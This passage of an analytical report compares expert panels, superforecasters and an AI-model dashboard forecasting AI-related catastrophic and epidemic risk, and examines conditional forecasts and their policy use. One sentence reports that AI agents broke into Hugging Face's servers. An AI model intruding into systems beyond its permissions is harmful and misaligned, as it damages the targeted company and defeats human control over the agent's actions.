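Several explanations could combine to account for the gap. If the forecaster who gave the milestone a 10% chance is now 60% sure that AI has reached it, her estimate should be 0.97%, which is 0.8 percentage points above the risk without the milestone. If she also thinks that safeguards remove half of that increase, and that the test is only half as informative as she once believed, her estimate falls to about 0.37%. Together, these three moderate and defensible discounts bring her almost back to her original estimate.

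This arithmetic is consistent with the view that the 1.5% was an overestimate that better evidence corrected. Other points in favor of this view are that the thirteen-scenario format may have inflated the experts' answers, that superforecasters in the same survey expected less than a doubling, and that most of the forecasters who changed their estimates after the laboratory trial lowered them.

The order of events counts against this reading, because the second panel's estimate was already 0.3% before its members learned of the trial. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, while the forecasts concern 2028. If evidence did correct the estimate, it must have been something that the second panel knew in August 2025 and the first panel did not, and new safeguards are the best candidate.

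Others think the 0.3% understates a risk the experts had already recognized. In their view, conditional forecasts are valuable because people make them before they have anything to explain away. Once AI passes a test, it is easy to find reasons why the test never mattered, and three defensible discounts are what someone reluctant to change their mind would produce. The second panel's answers lend this view some support, since its baseline was less than half of what its predictions about the trial implied.

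The counterargument is that committing to a forecast early guards against later excuses but doesn't make the forecast accurate. The first panel's experts were guessing about a system that most of them thought was at least five years away, and they could reasonably revise their forecasts after seeing the real one. A difference between two groups' forecasts also isn't a contradiction in the way it would be for one person. The mismatch within the second panel is between medians that may belong to different members, and it became much smaller after the trial.

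Repeating the trial with newer models would help distinguish between the two readings if AI did help beginners this time. Forecasters who lowered their estimates because AI had failed to help beginners should raise them if it succeeds, and the panel has already put the risk at 0.7% for a success rate of 25%. If beginners reach that rate and the same forecasters still answer 0.2% or 0.3%, it will be much harder to argue that they were following the evidence.

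## Forecasts by expert panels and AI models in 2026

Tests like these require researchers to repeat their questions whenever AI advances, which is slow and expensive with human panels. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, covering human-caused epidemics and larger disasters. These forecasts can be compared with two surveys of human experts published the same year, although the surveys' main results concern broader categories of harm than epidemics.

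### Four AI models and their median

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score of AI ability, with at most one from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute publishes each model's forecasts and the median of the four.

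AIRO's epidemic forecasts concern the cumulative harm from AI-related incidents, whereas the 2025 panel's 0.3% was the chance of an epidemic whether or not AI had any part in it. AIRO's severity thresholds also count illness and economic damage, with $220 billion treated as equivalent to 100,000 deaths. For the panel that answered in late 2025, the equivalent figure was $1 trillion. An AI-assisted outbreak that killed 20,000 people and cost $300 billion would therefore meet AIRO's threshold but neither panel's. Comparing a figure on the dashboard with 0.3% would not show whether the AI models rate the risk higher or lower than the experts did.

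AIRO's headline forecasts are for a global catastrophe, an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked people similar questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The table combines AIRO's forecasts from 10 September with the LEAP results, some of which come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

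| Outcome and forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause, AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, median LEAP expert | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, median LEAP expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| The same expert forecast, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same expert forecast, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

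The AI models and the experts disagree mainly about the risk from AI. Subtracting the AI-caused risk from the total leaves a risk from all other causes by 2050 of roughly 2.5% in the models' forecasts and 2.2% in the experts'. The models answered three months after the experts. In between, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the break-in may explain part of the gap.

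Neither set of forecasts shows how much of the AI risk is biological. AIRO counts a catastrophe as AI-related if AI was its "proximate cause", and LEAP asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI. If a person released a pathogen with a chatbot's help, some forecasters would blame the chatbot and others the person. LEAP's participants disagreed about attribution. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others considered the non-AI routes large risks in their own right. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

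### Forecasts that depend on the next top score

AIRO bases its conditional forecasts on the ECI instead of a test in one field. Each AI model predicts the highest score that any model will have in six months, then forecasts the risk if the top score turns out higher or lower than its median prediction. In September, the median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a top score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, the forecast probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the published 0.47% to about 0.67%.

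This rise is much smaller than the fivefold one in the 2025 panel's answers, but the condition is also much less surprising. If the 75th-percentile score roughly represents all outcomes above the median, which by definition have a 50% chance, the rise can be at most a doubling, because the law of total probability requires the estimates for the faster and slower halves to average to the baseline. An estimate of 1.42 times the baseline in the faster half would then imply 0.58 times the baseline in the slower half, making the models' risk estimate almost two and a half times as high in the faster half as in the slower one.

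The LEAP experts considered more extreme conditions. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute summarizes the difference between the scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. The gap probably narrows after 2030 because slow progress until then does not rule out dangerous AI by 2050.

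A single forecaster could hold these experts' median forecasts without contradiction. Someone who forecast 0.3% overall, 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress could give rapid progress at most about a 24% chance, assuming that no other path was safer than the slow one. The figures for 2050 give a limit of 25%.

AIRO's design makes it easier to check whether the models update as their conditional forecasts imply. The top ECI score will be known by the middle of March 2027, and the institute can then ask the same models about the same risk again. If the score lands near the 75th percentile and nothing else relevant has happened, their estimates should be about 40% higher. Researchers can also ask AI models about many more outcomes, dates and levels of severity than a person would tolerate.

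### A panel that changes as AI improves

The institute selects AIRO's forecasters by the same index it uses to measure AI progress. A jump in AI ability will therefore often bring a new model onto the panel, and the published risk could change because the new model forecasts differently.

Replacing one of the four models could change the published median substantially. At launch, their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so both of those must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. If a new model that also forecast 1.5% replaced any model other than Opus 5, the median would fall to between 3% and 4.5%, even if nothing in the world had changed.

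Less than two weeks after the launch, Harford (2026) reported in *The problem with P(doom)* that the AI forecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 below 5%, though his figure for all causes was still 8.5%. The models may have changed their answers, or he may have read the dashboard differently. Readers can work out why a median has moved only by looking at the individual forecasts. The institute could make this easier by running the old and new models side by side whenever it changes the panel.

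Language models' risk estimates also vary with the kind of model. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) to 13.2% for one costing $16. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so if the same pattern holds for the questions on AIRO, its figures might rise as stronger models join. However, Kauk found no such trend by release date, and price is only a rough measure of ability.

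His results also raise doubts about how independent the four forecasters are. The middle 90% of the AI models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while those of 1,321 AI researchers asked the same question ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, researchers or forecasters. AIRO's panel at launch came from only two companies, so its members may have even more in common. Models that have read about the 2025 survey could also repeat its 0.3% without assessing the risk, as some human forecasters may have done.

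Asking a model once isn't enough either, because nearly half of the variation among single answers in Kauk's data came from differences between runs of the same model at the same setting. Averaging five runs removed most of this noise.

### Skill on ordinary questions

The institute argues that the AI models can be trusted because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting ability. This is good evidence of accuracy on questions that resolve soon and where both outcomes are reasonably common. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy on a 0.47% risk, and the same is true of a good tournament record for human forecasters.

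Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the institute's researchers, reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the researchers tested them about a year earlier. The models did not seem to fully grasp the idea of a condition. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. They were working on a new test.

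They also described how an AI model told to adopt the view that AI will advance quickly gives higher estimates on every question about AI without really working out the implications. This could explain part of the 1.42-fold rise. A control question about a risk that the ECI should not affect, such as an asteroid strike, would help test for this, and adding one would take almost no effort with AI forecasters.

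A conditional forecast can be correct without showing what causes the risk. To study this, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure the change's effect. This lets them test whether AI models distinguish "what will happen if we observe this" from "what will happen if we make this happen". Both questions have answers that can be checked in the game, but a forecaster who does well at it may still misjudge catastrophes that have no precedent.

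AI progress has been hard for both people and AI models to predict. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. The article lists this among several underestimates. If AIRO's models are also underestimating the ECI, their own conditional forecasts imply that their baseline is too low. If their 75th-percentile score is the realistic expectation, their baseline should already be 0.67%.

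### Smaller disasters that people can observe

Harford sees an advantage in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, because people can observe such losses, which may tell us something about the larger risks. LEAP asked a similar question about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

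Such events would provide evidence sooner than epidemics, but much of it would be about dangers other than biological ones. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A power failure that killed 60 people would seem to support their forecasts about AI risk in general, but it would provide little evidence about whether AI helps anyone make a virus.

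### The Delphi study's much higher estimates

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew the subject forecast the harm over the following five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

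The experts' average probability of a catastrophe in the category that includes biological weapons was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards against AI risks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, it fell to 12%. The researchers deliberately kept their description of these safeguards short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

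Different definitions of catastrophe account for much of the gap between 21% and the LEAP experts' 0.3%. The Delphi study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. LEAP and AIRO define it as the deaths of about 800 million people. The Delphi category also combines biological weapons with chemical and nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, so no epidemic forecast can be derived from it.

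The financial threshold may matter most. The Delphi researchers first set it at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after pilot tests because some risks already did more than $10 billion in damage each year. Losses could still plausibly reach $100 billion over five years. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress was slow. At that pace, losses from 2026 to 2030 would total around $170 billion. Much of this is fraud, which the Delphi study rated separately, and AI would be responsible for only part of the total. But an expert who added up losses over the period could forecast a catastrophic level of damage without expecting any single disaster.

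The Delphi study also reports averages, whereas the epidemic surveys report medians. The two can differ widely, as they did among the AI researchers whose answers Kauk used for comparison, where the median was 5% and the average 16.2%. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, a 21% average would correspond to a median of about 6.5%.

Different definitions probably do not explain the whole gap between the forecasts, though. LEAP's smaller event has the same $100 billion threshold and needs only 50 deaths, so it should be easier to reach than the Delphi catastrophe. Both LEAP groups gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens by 2050. Multiplying that by the LEAP experts' 62% gives about 16% for all AI-driven causes together. The Delphi experts gave 21% to a single category over a slightly shorter period.

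Saeri and colleagues acknowledge reasons their panel might be more worried than others. The experts specialize in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters. Some nominated themselves, and all rated only the risks closest to their own work.

The study's 24 probabilities cannot be added together because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study. For example, an AI model that helped someone design a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

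### What is public about the use of forecasts

Researchers often present these forecasts as a reason to act. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the Delphi study, called its findings "a call to arms" and said that risks of 10% would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. Saeri and colleagues make a similar comparison with American dam safety guidelines. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the study's definition of catastrophe includes purely financial losses, while the public fears nuclear accidents and dam failures mainly because they kill people.

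There is less public evidence that forecasts have changed particular decisions. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, says its work has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities, as well as research at American and British government agencies. He also says the institute has advised senior American national security officials, and he believes its research on AI and biology has affected important decisions. He made these claims while defending the funding of forecasting research, and says confidentiality prevents him from giving most of the details. The institute shares case studies with its funders, who judge their value. Rosenberg agreed with a critic who said that a forecast having informed a policy does not show that its influence was good.

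The example Rosenberg can describe openly concerns funding for AI benchmarks. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. He says this partly inspired Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, to invite proposals for better ones, and the foundation's public announcement cites the tournament. This is a real effect, but it is far from influencing a decision about whether to release a model that is good at virology.

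Harford doubts that exchanging probabilities of doom helps people decide how to regulate AI. He recalls a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast total demand for computing power without considering whether customers would want mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government that learns only that the risk of an epidemic has risen by 42% still doesn't know whether to regulate DNA suppliers, AI companies or neither. The 2025 panel's forecasts with safeguards were more useful for such decisions, and Rosenberg says that policymakers often find conditional forecasts the most helpful. AIRO's white paper includes preliminary forecasts for policy scenarios.

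Under one proposal for regulating advanced AI, a dashboard would show the forecast probability of a biological disaster within one, three, six and twelve months if a company deployed a given model. A high enough probability would trigger regulatory oversight, and any pause would end once the forecast had stayed low for a fixed period. The system would have to perform well against human forecasters before anyone relied on it.

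That proof would be hard to get. A yearly risk of 0.3% is about 0.025% a month, so a regulator would be choosing a threshold among probabilities too small for a short test of accuracy to tell apart. The median could also cross the threshold because a new AI model joined the panel. Companies are more likely to release models that have passed their safety tests, so forecasters who assume a release may also assume good test results. Their estimates would then be too low for a regulator considering an untested model.
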